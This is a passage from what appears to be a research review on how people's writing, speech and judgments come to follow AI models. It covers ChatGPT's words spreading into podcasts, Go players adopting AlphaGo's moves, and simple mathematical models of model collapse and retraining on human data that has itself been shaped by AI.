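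The experiment measures the effect of one more ChatGPT session on people who mostly knew it already. More than 80% of Middlebury students were using AI at the time. If two years of chatbots had made all their essays more alike, that would have affected both groups equally, and the difference between the groups would still have been zero.

The control group's essays provide a small clue about such earlier effects. Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text in the group's first essays but only 0.3% in the second. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the 6.6% arose partly because some students naturally write like AI, perhaps after exposure to it. But students who had absorbed an AI style should have written that way both times, so unauthorised AI use more likely explains much of the 6.6%. A polished style may also be less apparent in a rushed essay.

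### Creative ideas after five days with ChatGPT

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied longer contact and did find lasting similarity between ideas. Every day for a week, 61 college students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, then proposed new features for a product. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them worked with GPT-4 in ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked without AI on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when a follow-up survey asked for creative uses of a sponge. The table gives the average cosine similarity between ideas in the listing task.

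| Day | ChatGPT available to the AI group | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | Yes | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The researchers report a highly significant difference on day 30 (p ≤ 0.001). By then, the AI group's ideas were about as creative as the control group's, so the students seem to have lost the benefit of ChatGPT while their ideas stayed more alike.

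There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The sample is small, and each idea appears in many pairs, so a test that treated the pairs as independent would overstate its significance. The gap between the groups also doubled from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, whereas the after-effect of five days' use should fade. Another measure, the area the ideas covered on a map of their embeddings, showed no difference on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. This may be because students who had grown used to ChatGPT kept using it during the month, or even used it to answer the survey.

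Liu and colleagues describe the later ideas as "AI-like", but they measured how similar the students' ideas were to one another, not to ChatGPT's. The result is therefore evidence of homogenization but doesn't establish convergence toward AI.

In their meta-analysis, de Rooij and Biskjaer conclude only that homogenization "may persist beyond co-creative episodes". That caution seems right. Liu and colleagues' students used ChatGPT on five days, while Contractor and Reyes' students used it for at most 35 minutes, so the different results could reflect the amount of contact. They could also reflect the task, because listing uses for a sponge for three minutes leaves less room for personal knowledge than writing an essay.

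### Picking up a chatbot's words

The best experimental evidence of carryover concerns individual words and comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended with data up to April 2026. The researchers varied what a chatbot said and observed whether people's speech changed, which tests dependence directly.

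The experiment had 496 participants, all native English speakers recruited online. Each played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot by text. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two names for things in the pictures, such as "mug" or "cup", and randomly assigned which name each participant saw. After each round, participants described the picture aloud. After the game, they spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described nine new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined human partner.

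In these final descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the chatbot's word was assigned at random, participants' own preferences can't explain the difference.

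People also pick up words from one another, and the researchers say they do so about as much as they do from a chatbot. But one chatbot talks to far more people than any human does. In the experiment, some participants saw "mug" and others saw "cup", so the group probably used a normal mixture of the two words, even though many individual choices depended on the chatbot.

Suppose one chatbot says "mug" to everyone. The experiment suggests that, among people who use only one of the two words, about 72% would then say "mug" and 28% would say "cup". The chance that two of them use the same word would be about 59%, compared with 50% if they had been evenly split without the chatbot. But if nearly everyone had said "cup" to begin with, the same chatbot would make the group more varied. The effect on diversity depends on whether the model tends to use words that are already common.

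The experiment measured only what people said a few minutes later. It can't show whether they were still saying "mug" the following week, or whether people who talk to chatbots every day bring many such words into their ordinary speech.

### Words favoured by ChatGPT in podcasts

Yakura and colleagues looked for these longer-term effects in podcasts. They identified the words ChatGPT favours by having GPT models edit texts from before its release and recording which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

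They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each favoured word if ChatGPT had not come out. For each one, they chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked the favoured word's before the release. This method is called a synthetic control. Any gap between the two after the release is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. The table shows the gap for "delve", measured by the share of episodes that contain the word.

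| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology podcasts, the initial rise in the use of "delve" has a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was smaller or absent where people were probably less exposed to ChatGPT, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, the same words showed no rise on average.

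### The problem of scripted speech

A spoken word is evidence of carryover only if the speaker chose it. Yakura and colleagues first studied 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that the same words had become more common, but academics often read from a script or notes that a chatbot could have written. Podcasts have this problem too, since some hosts read their introductions or whole episodes from a script.

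The researchers therefore filtered 1.4 million podcast episodes. They kept only those in which at least two people took turns speaking, then trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. Human raters labelled its training data by listening for signs such as hesitations, repetitions and corrections. The classifier was about 90% accurate, and 824,634 episodes passed both filters.

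Even a small number of remaining scripts could produce the whole 44% rise. If 10% of the episodes that passed were scripted, and scripts and conversations used "delve" equally often before ChatGPT, the share of scripts containing the word would have to grow to 5.4 times its earlier level. That is possible, since "delve" became about nine times as frequent in CHI papers between 2022 and 2024, but it would require chatbots to have written many of the scripts. An accuracy of 90% also doesn't mean that 10% of the remaining episodes are scripted. The picture-guessing experiment makes this explanation less necessary by showing that people pick up a chatbot's words.

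Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a smaller collection, drawn from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to confirm that it was unscripted. From each podcast, they took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, for a total of 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words.

They tracked 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI. Together, these words became about 23% more common, while 87 comparison words with similar meanings rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. Individual words were less consistent. "Surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" rose significantly, but "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but only from about 31 uses to 50, so this could also be chance.

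The comparison is less balanced than it looks, because episodes vary in length. Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, supplied 21% of the pre-2022 words and 31% of the post-2022 words, so the average could shift even if nobody changed how they spoke. The rise in "align" might also reflect a change of topic, since AI researchers use the word to mean making models follow human intentions, and technology podcasts had more reason to discuss AI after 2022.

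The two podcast studies and the experiment are good evidence that people have adopted some of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Yakura and colleagues go further and conclude that human language "can no longer be treated as an independent external anchor" against model collapse. Their results support only the narrower claim that a few dozen words became more common, and that some of them soon became less common again.

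The more important result for rare cases is that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become less common in podcasts. This is reassuring, but the study included only words that appeared in at least 20 episodes a month, so it couldn't have detected the loss of rarer words. It also didn't look at phrases, arguments or ideas.

AI may influence people who don't use chatbots. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study by Sourati and colleagues, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who don't use language models are starting to write more like them. His team's study didn't record who used AI, so it can't confirm this. Yakura and colleagues simulated a word spreading through a social network in which many people talk to one source that never changes its preference. The word reached people who had no contact with the source, which makes indirect influence plausible. How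 far a word would spread in practice depends on networks nobody has measured.

### Avoiding the signs of AI

In the last six months of the podcast data, speakers used "delve" less often than they would have without ChatGPT, according to the synthetic control. Across all categories the shortfall was 35%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 57%.

Speakers may be saying "delve" less often because they are avoiding a known sign of AI, or because they are following OpenAI's newer models, which Yakura and colleagues found use the word less often than people do. The same two explanations are possible for the word's decline in CHI papers, and under either one, usage would depend on the models.

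Some writers say they avoid features associated with AI writing. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he now tries not to use em dashes and worries that readers will mistake his writing for a chatbot's.

*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, tested what happens when people repeatedly edit a text to make it sound more human. Participants edited a news article in turn, each starting from the previous person's version. They had to make the text unlike the output of a simulated language model that had already adopted the earlier participants' strategies, so a strategy that had worked for one person was not supposed to help the next.

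Participants in every chain kept finding changes that they thought made the text sound more human, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. Sentence structure showed no comparable change, and errors increased only slightly in the early rounds. Groups that want to set themselves apart usually invent new words, so Mezeklieva had reason to expect more varied vocabulary. Her participants simplified the text instead, perhaps because they had no way to agree on new words.

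This result concerns variety within each text, so it doesn't show that different people's writing became more alike. Because the participants were following instructions, the experiment also doesn't show how often people edit this way by choice. The result does suggest that moving away from AI writing won't necessarily restore the variety that AI writing lacks.

When people avoid words they associate with AI, their writing becomes less like a model's, but the model still determines which words they avoid. A new model trained on their text will learn that people seldom use "delve", which is true, but only because an earlier model overused the word.

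Avoiding AI's habits can also keep a writer's style dependent on AI for a long time. As Mezeklieva points out, language models learn from human writing, including people's attempts to sound human. Once models learn to leave out em dashes, leaving them out no longer distinguishes a writer from a machine, and writers who still want to sound human have to check what models do now and change their style again.

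When writers avoid a word because of AI, the words they use instead may still carry some independent signal, since the choice can reflect their own habits. Knowing that someone avoids "delve" doesn't tell you whether she will write "examine", "dig into" or a completely different sentence.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a longer record of what people do after contact with AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals have since made AI programs part of their daily training. They play tournaments without AI help, so their tournament games show what they have learned from the programs.

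*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence, including work by Shin and colleagues (2023), that professional Go players' moves at first became more novel, with players departing from known sequences earlier and more often. This can happen even if AI makes people's work more alike, because Youngblood and colleagues define novelty as how far something departs from what came before, and diversity as how much the members of a group differ from one another. If every professional switched to the same new opening, their first games with it would be highly novel, but there would be no diversity among them.

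Professional Go players learned some of their new moves from AI programs. *PGD* (2022) and *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), two collections of professional games, both show that players' moves matched an AI program's preferred moves much more often after 2016. Most of the increase was in the first 50 moves, where positions recur from game to game and players can memorise the program's recommendations. Part of the increase may reflect better play, since a strong move is likely to match a strong program's choice wherever the player learned it.

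It is less clear that AI has made Go openings more uniform over the long term. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of four centuries of games in which superhuman AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was falling before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Players in a large, connected group can copy one another's openings without AI.

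Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied how players handle the whole board, not just openings, by measuring what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, they identified the groups of stones and the areas that neither player controlled yet. They then added a stone at a random point, used the Go program KataGo to estimate how control of the board would change, and repeated this many times. Two groups, or a group and an area, are strongly linked if control of both tends to change together. The tension score is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. It is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked and a single move can affect several of them.

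By this measure, professionals have moved closer to AI. Their games after 2016 have more tension than their earlier games, and when tension peaks in the middle of the game, it is only slightly lower than in games by the program Leela Zero. Their simpler habits have not converged. A mixed group of AI programs plays farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than human professionals do, and professionals have moved slightly away from the programs on all three measures since 2016.

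The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole change to AlphaGo. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to a previous generation of Go programs, but it isn't obvious what professionals would have learned from them, since no program beat a top professional on equal terms until AlphaGo. AI may have strengthened a trend that had already begun, as with the growing word length in CHI papers.

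New moves that players learned from a program are not independent signal, even if they look new compared with older human games. If 500 professionals adopt an opening that a program discovered, a model trained on their games will mostly learn what the program had already found.

People can also add something new to what they learn from a machine. Youngblood and colleagues report that AlphaGo led professional Go players to reconsider long-standing judgments about which arrangements of stones are strong, and that novelty increased without direct copying. A player who drops an old rule because of AlphaGo may discover a continuation that no program has considered. That discovery could teach a new model something the old one didn't know, although it isn't independent signal in the strict sense, because it would not exist if AlphaGo had played differently.

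Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers included three AI agents in the first generation of a group whose members learned from their predecessors. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only about one in 600 people had found alone. The strategy spread and survived through four later generations made up entirely of humans. In this case AI preserved a rare idea that people might otherwise have missed, but a researcher who collected data only from the last generation would see humans using the strategy and no sign that it came from AI.

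Go programs don't need independent human games. AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves, and the result of each game showed whether a new strategy worked. Most writing has no such final score, and a language model can't learn how people talk or what they think by practising against itself.

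## What happens to models when human data moves with them

For written language, then, each new model has to learn from people who have been using the previous one. Several researchers have described this loop mathematically. Their equations can show what follows if, say, writers always drift back to their own habits or never do, but not which of these is true.

### A human source that stays the same

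Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the simplest case. In each round, a share L of the training set comes from the last model, and the rest comes from people whose writing never changes. He assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so each model reproduces the word probabilities of its training set exactly. For every word in every context,

new model = L × last model + (1 − L) × human text.

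Subtracting the human probability from both sides gives

new gap = L × old gap,

where the gap is the difference between the model's probability and the human one. If L is 0.5, the gap halves each round, and 0.031 of it is left after five rounds. Even if 90% of each training set is synthetic, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

The gap can close even if the share of human data keeps shrinking, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Hardt's condition is that the sum of the human shares over all future rounds must be infinite. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and the gap goes to zero. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to less than 0.65, and half of the original gap never closes.

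Many developers keep their old data and add to it, which preserves any early distortion and slows the correction. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−f), where t is the number of rounds and f is the human share of the newly added data. If the first pool is as large as each later addition, and half of each addition is human, 45% of the gap is left after five rounds and 11% after a hundred. This is consistent with the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that keeping old data protects models, because their first pool was the data they wanted to match, so there was no gap to close.

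Hardt's equations describe how a model corrects an error but not how it loses rare cases, because they assume an unlimited sample, which includes even the rarest phrases. With L = 1, a model that trains only on its own output never changes. The models in the collapse experiments trained on finite samples, which can miss rare phrases, and got steadily worse.

### Why a weak signal can win

Hardt's result on text is one case of a broader claim about predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough. The paper compares this stable point to an echo chamber. People respond to the model by producing data that fit it, so the data give its developer no reason to change it, even if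 a different model would do better.

The new paper drops the requirement that the influence be small. Take a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions. Suppose watch time is 10% the video's quality and 90% the platform's own prediction. Retraining then gives

new prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old prediction.

If the quality is 5 and the first prediction is 0, the next predictions are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.36, and they keep rising toward 5. This happens even though each new prediction gives the previous one nine times as much weight as quality, because the same quality value enters every round while the influence of the first prediction fades.

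If the feedback factor is 1 or more, the predictions in this example grow without limit. Hardt proves that the developer can prevent this by penalising large predictions strongly enough or by rescaling them after each round. Retraining then recovers the right ranking of the videos, though not their absolute scores.

The proof assumes that some part of the outcome is independent of the model, that data is unlimited, and that every kind of case stays represented in the data, which is a strong condition for rare cases. Where feedback differs between kinds of videos, the rescaling method also requires that the feedback reflect only quality. Hardt allows the signal to change over time, and shows that under suitable conditions the starting model's influence still disappears and retraining follows the signal if it settles. But the signal he has in mind changes for reasons unrelated to the model.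 If viewers' idea of quality changes because of what the platform has shown them, the retrained model will learn the changed idea.

### When some human text follows the model

What happens if the human text itself partly follows the last model? The answer here is a toy calculation that extends Hardt's equation, not one of his results. Let m be the fraction of human text that is model-driven, meaning that it has the word probabilities of the last model, and let the rest be as it always was. Only the rest carries independent signal, so the independent share of the training set is

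(1 − L)(1 − m),

and in each round the gap shrinks to 1 minus this share. The table assumes L = 0.5.

| Model-driven fraction of human text (m) | Independent share | Gap left after five rounds | Rounds until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.078 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 44 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Modest influence does little damage. At m = 0.2, the model needs three more rounds to get equally close to the original human distribution. At m = 0.8, it needs more than six times as many rounds. The correction stops only when people follow the model completely.

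L and m have the same effect in this formula, but a developer can do far more about L. With L = 0.5 and m = 0.8, a perfect detector that removed every machine-written text would raise the independent share only from 0.1 to 0.2.

Human data can also lose all its independent signal in one context while the average m stays low. Hardt's equation applies to each context separately, so each context has its own independent share. If people write freely about their families but always follow the model when they explain code, m might be 0.2 overall and 1 for code explanations. The model would then keep learning how people talk about their families, but human data would never correct its errors about how they explain code.

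### When the human baseline moves

In that calculation, people who follow the model still have a habit of their own to return to, and the unaffected part of their writing never changes. A second toy calculation removes this anchor. In each round, people's usual way of writing moves a fraction k of the way toward the model and stays there. This is carryover that never wears off:

next model = L × model + (1 − L) × people

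next people = (1 − k) × people + k × model

If L = 0.5 and k = 0.05, and people use a phrase in 100 of every 100,000 texts while the first model never uses it, then after one round the model uses it in 50 and people use it in 95. After two rounds the figures are 72.5 and 92.75, and both eventually settle at about 91.

You can find the meeting point without running the rounds. In each round the model covers half of the remaining gap and people cover a twentieth of it, so the model always moves ten times as far. They meet one eleventh of the way from people to the first model. In general, the first model's weight in the final blend is

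k / (1 − L + k),

which is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. More synthetic data makes people give up more ground, because the model moves toward them more slowly. With L = 0.9 and the same k, the first model's weight is 33%.

The loss in human writing is permanent but limited, and hard to notice. At the end, people and the model use the phrase equally often, so a developer who compares the model with current human writing finds no error. The developer could detect the change only by using text from before the first model.

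So far each model copies its training set faithfully. Real systems often favour typical outputs, since developers trade diversity for quality. Suppose that each new model uses rare phrases only half as often as its training set does:

next model = ½ × [L × model + (1 − L) × people]

People follow the same rule as before. The table shows how many texts per 100,000 contain the phrase, starting with a model trained only on human text.

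| Round | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 94.5 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 52 | 18 |
| 50 | 19 | 7 |

Now there is no meeting point above zero. To find the long-run rate, let x be the model's frequency divided by people's. People keep 95% of their own frequency and add 5% of the model's, so in each round their frequency is multiplied by 0.95 + 0.05x. The model's new frequency is 0.25x + 0.25 times people's old one. For the ratio to stay at x, the model's frequency must shrink by the same factor as people's:

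x(0.95 + 0.05x) = 0.25x + 0.25

The solution is x = 0.348, and the factor is 0.967, so the phrase becomes about 3.3% rarer each round in both human writing and the model's output. Its frequency halves about every 21 rounds.

This happens only when both forces act together. If people don't move (k = 0), the model settles at a third of the human frequency and stays there, which is bad for the model but doesn't change how often people use the phrase. If people move but the models copy faithfully, the loss stops at 9%. When both forces act, each model uses the phrase a little less often than the data it learned from, and people then adjust to that lower frequency.

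The speed of the decline depends heavily on the invented assumption that each model keeps 50% of the phrase's frequency. If each model kept 95%, the phrase would decline by about 0.4% a round and take nearly 160 rounds to become half as common. If a round is a year, even the faster decline takes two decades to reach that point.

### Writers who don't move

The decline eventually stops if some writers are unaffected. If a tenth of writers never change, their writing keeps the phrase in at least 10 of every 100,000 human texts in every round, however rarely others use it. As the other writers use it less, these 10 texts make up a larger share of those that still contain the phrase, until they replace what the models remove.

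The level at which this happens is low. Once the other writers stop moving, they must be using the phrase exactly as often as the model does. Call that frequency y. The human text then contains 10 + 0.9y, and the model's rule gives

y = ½ × [0.5y + 0.5(10 + 0.9y)],

so y is about 4.8. The average over all writers is about 14, down from 100, and the unaffected tenth of writers accounts for 70% of the remaining uses. If half of all writers were unaffected, the average would settle at 60.

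*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) proves a related result for writers who are only partly influenced by a language model. In the paper's setup, each writer has a fixed preferred style and aims for a mixture of that style and the language model's. A writer with a conformity of 0.8 aims for 80% the language model's style and 20% her own. The language model, in turn, partly retrains on what the writers produce.

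They prove that if every author's conformity is below 1, the system settles on a state that does not depend on the first model. The final model is a weighted average of the authors' preferred styles, with more weight on authors who conform less. If two authors contribute equal amounts of text and have conformities of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5, so the second author's style gets five sixths of the weight.

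The result excludes the case in which every author conforms fully. Nobody's preferred style then has any weight, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Apart from a small difference in timing, this case is the same as the drifting baseline with faithful copying, where the first model keeps 9% of the blend. The two calculations therefore differ only in whether they assume that people have a style of their own that keeps pulling them back. The evidence on carryover gives some support to that assumption. People's use of "delve" in podcasts fell back after its initial rise, and students' second essays showed no detectable effect of ChatGPT a week after they had used it. But neither finding covers years of daily use.

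An anchor preserves independence better than it preserves variety. When all writers have a conformity of 0.8, the difference between any two writers' styles shrinks to a fifth of the difference between their preferred styles. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds whether the model stays fixed or is retrained on the writers' text. Retraining changes only the common style that the writers move toward.

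Personalised models preserve more of the differences between authors. If each author has her own model, and her text carries two thirds of the weight in that model's updates from human text, the differences shrink only to 43% of their original size. In simulations with 100 authors and ten invented features of style, the diversity score after 200 steps was 0.171 when each model learned only from its own author, compared with 0.057 when every model received the same feedback.

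Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much authors would choose to conform. In their model, authors gain from sounding polished, lose by giving up their own style, and value being distinct from others. When one author conforms, the others become less distinct, but the one who conforms doesn't bear that loss. For example, with the reward for polish set to 3 and the values for authenticity and distinctiveness each set to 1, authors choose a conformity of 0.67, while 0.5 would be best for the group. Diversity would be 2.25 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.67. This result follows from the payoffs the researchers chose, and they present none of their parameters as estimates of real behaviour.

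### Sampling noise and genetic drift

All of these equations assume unlimited data, so a phrase can become very rare without ever disappearing. In a finite sample, it can also disappear by chance. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. A rare surname can die out in a small village because its last few bearers happen to have no children.

The Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift, treats each generation as a random sample of the one before. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* that a language model retrained on its own text behaves this way, with words in place of gene variants. Drift ends when one variant has replaced all the others, which biologists call fixation. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the corresponding state of a language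 model, in which it always produces the same token.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that the simplest version, a model of single-word frequencies, is exactly Wright–Fisher drift when each synthetic batch replaces the whole corpus. On average, a rare word's frequency doesn't change from one round to the next, but a word that disappears can't come back. The steady halving in the second toy calculation is instead what biologists call selection, because it pushes every rare phrase in the same direction. Yoon and colleagues saw selection in an image model, where a setting that controls how closely images follow their prompts determined whether the images became blurred or oversaturated over several rounds. They attributed this to the setting favouring certain images over others, which moves the average.

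Fresh human data plays the part of immigration. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measures diversity by the probability that two random draws from a model differ. Without fresh data and with n samples per round, this diversity shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n each round. If the developer adds R real samples in every round, and R is small compared with n, diversity settles at about

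2R / (2R + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per round keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%, whether the rest of the training set has a thousand items or a billion.

This result concerns the final level of diversity, whereas Hardt's concerns the speed of correction, which depends on the share of human data. In a larger training set, ten real samples are a smaller share and correct less in each round, but a larger sample also loses less diversity by chance. These two effects cancel, so the final level of diversity stays the same. Gilestro finds a parallel in real language models, where about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on about twenty times as much data as the smallest.

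Ten samples are too few to preserve rare cases, however, and this measure, like any average over pairs, barely changes when they disappear. If people use a phrase in one text out of 10,000, each round needs about 10,000 human texts for a 63% chance of including it even once. Gilestro calls this a lower bound because the next model may still lose a phrase that appears only once.

Model-driven writing reduces this count. If 80% of the 10,000 human texts follow a model that no longer uses the phrase, its chance of appearing falls to 18%, and the developer would need 50,000 texts to restore the original chance. General diversity would barely fall, because ten texts are enough to keep 95% of it and 2,000 remain. Indirect influence could therefore cause a serious loss of rare cases with little change in a measure of overall diversity.

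More human text helps only while its source still contains what the model has lost. In Gilestro's simulations, immigration (the addition of real data) usually draws on a fixed distribution. In one simulation, however, the population adopts its own collapsed output as the new reference, and adding real data later doesn't bring the lost items back. The closest human equivalent is writing that has changed so much that nobody uses a particular phrase any more.

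Trained networks don't follow the theory exactly. Gilestro found that two kinds of sequence-generating network gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image network concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. When it was trained on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct types to one within fifteen rounds, but including about 10% real data preserved all thirty. So the assumption that models make rare phrases rarer fits some systems better than others.

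How a developer distributes a fixed amount of human text across topics also matters. In a simulation with 1,000 items in ten topics, Gilestro used the same number of real samples either on one topic or evenly across all ten. Concentrating the samples preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them preserved 7% of rare items.

### Publication as a filter

People also influence future training data by choosing which machine text to publish. Riis's second main result concerns this choice for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. If everything the models generate is published, the public text becomes "shallow", meaning a model with a short memory can reproduce its statistics and a longer memory no longer helps. Riis proves that deeper structure can persist if text is selected for correctness, quality or novelty, and the standard requires structure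 that a short-memory model can't produce.

The proofs cover only certain gradual selection rules and n-gram models, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations. He illustrates the process with a model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Without a filter, unusual word combinations disappeared over ten rounds and the text became more generic. A filter that kept only text the model could easily continue made the output more repetitive.

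The result is only partly encouraging for the problem this report covers. A software test rejects bad code no matter how many programmers use chatbots, but an editor's sense of good prose may have changed through reading AI text. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) calls this "normative feedback", in which familiar phrasing comes to seem appropriate and people then select for it. If that happens, human selection carries less independent signal, just as human writing does.

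Liapis and Panagopoulos offer a conceptual account, without data or proofs of their own. They describe a case in which people depend on the models even though machine text doesn't change the language people use. If writers take from a chatbot the same phrases they would have used anyway, frequencies don't change, so word counts would not reveal that the chatbot now helps keep those phrases in use. If the next model dropped one of the phrases, those writers might drop it too.

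### Loops of belief and ability

Opinions can enter the same loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who each make noisy measurements of some quantity and consult the same AI system. The AI forms its estimate from everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier views, so they count those views twice.

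Confidence that starts with the AI passes to every person, discounted by how much each one trusts the AI. It then returns, discounted by how much the AI trusts each person. One round trip multiplies it by

number of people × trust in the AI × the AI's trust in each person.

If this product is above 1, old confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never converges on the truth, and in their numerical simulations it becomes certain of a false value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction raises the product above 1.

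The theorem holds for people who never find out that the AI has been learning from them. The researchers note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, which could keep the product below 1. They leave open the effects of fact-checking and of knowledge that models gain independently of people.

Their simulation replaced people with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which stated opinions on four controversial topics and consulted another copy as an authority. The agents' opinions converged, and their confidence rose. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how a language model plays a trusting person and doesn't establish how far real people would follow an authority.

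Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after new GPT versions came out. This is the only evidence in these studies that people's own text changes as one model replaces another. It is suggestive but not conclusive, because a new version can also attract different users or be used for different tasks. The researchers also found that diversity rose over time in some cases.

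Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use equations to link human ability, data quality and model capability. Greater human ability improves data quality, which improves model capability, while reliance on AI (u, from 0 to 1) reduces human ability and adds synthetic text to the data. They simulate growth, a stable balance and decline. They also report a critical level of reliance beyond which the system shifts from a good outcome to a bad one.

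The first equation assumes that reliance reduces human ability, so the decline in ability isn't a finding. The tipping point is also doubtful, because with the linear relations that Wu and colleagues use in their simulation, the equations have exactly one equilibrium for every u above zero, and it is always stable. More reliance lowers that equilibrium gradually. Their simulation shows a steady decline, and they place the threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most. They say they have not validated the equations quantitatively, and describe them as a framework for studying possible feedback.

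### Which parameters researchers have measured

The best estimates related to L measure the machine share of published text, and Liapis and Panagopoulos collect several. People had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of peer reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. By late 2024, about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones was AI-assisted. These shares are probably higher now, and they describe particular genres, not any developer's training set. For the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions, Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data was synthetic.

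Researchers have measured m only in narrow settings. In the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues, the chatbot's choice of word raised people's use of it by 35 percentage points, so m for those words was about 0.35 a few minutes later. That figure can't be used for ordinary writing, where m would have to cover sentences, arguments and ideas, and would vary by subject.

Systems differ in how much each new model reduces the frequency of rare cases. Experiments have measured the loss of rare words in small models, but the halving in the toy calculation is not an estimate for any commercial chatbot. Researchers also have not established how many writers are unaffected, or how strongly the rest return to their own style.

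No study has measured k, which would require following the same people's unassisted writing through several generations of models. The value of k may also change over time. The rise and fall of "delve" in podcasts suggests that people can move toward a model's vocabulary and then away from it within a few years, but every calculation with a fixed k assumes that they keep moving toward the model.

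## Human preferences that follow the model

People also shape models without writing anything. A developer shows raters two or more answers to the same question, and they pick the best one. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked, often using a second model trained to predict the raters' choices. People have a similar influence when they choose which AI text to publish.

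Raters' choices between a model's answers only provide information about outputs the model produced. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one answer out of 1,000, and raters make 10,000 comparisons between two answers. Only about 20 of those comparisons will include the phrase, which is too few to learn much about whether people like it, and there will be none if the model never uses it.

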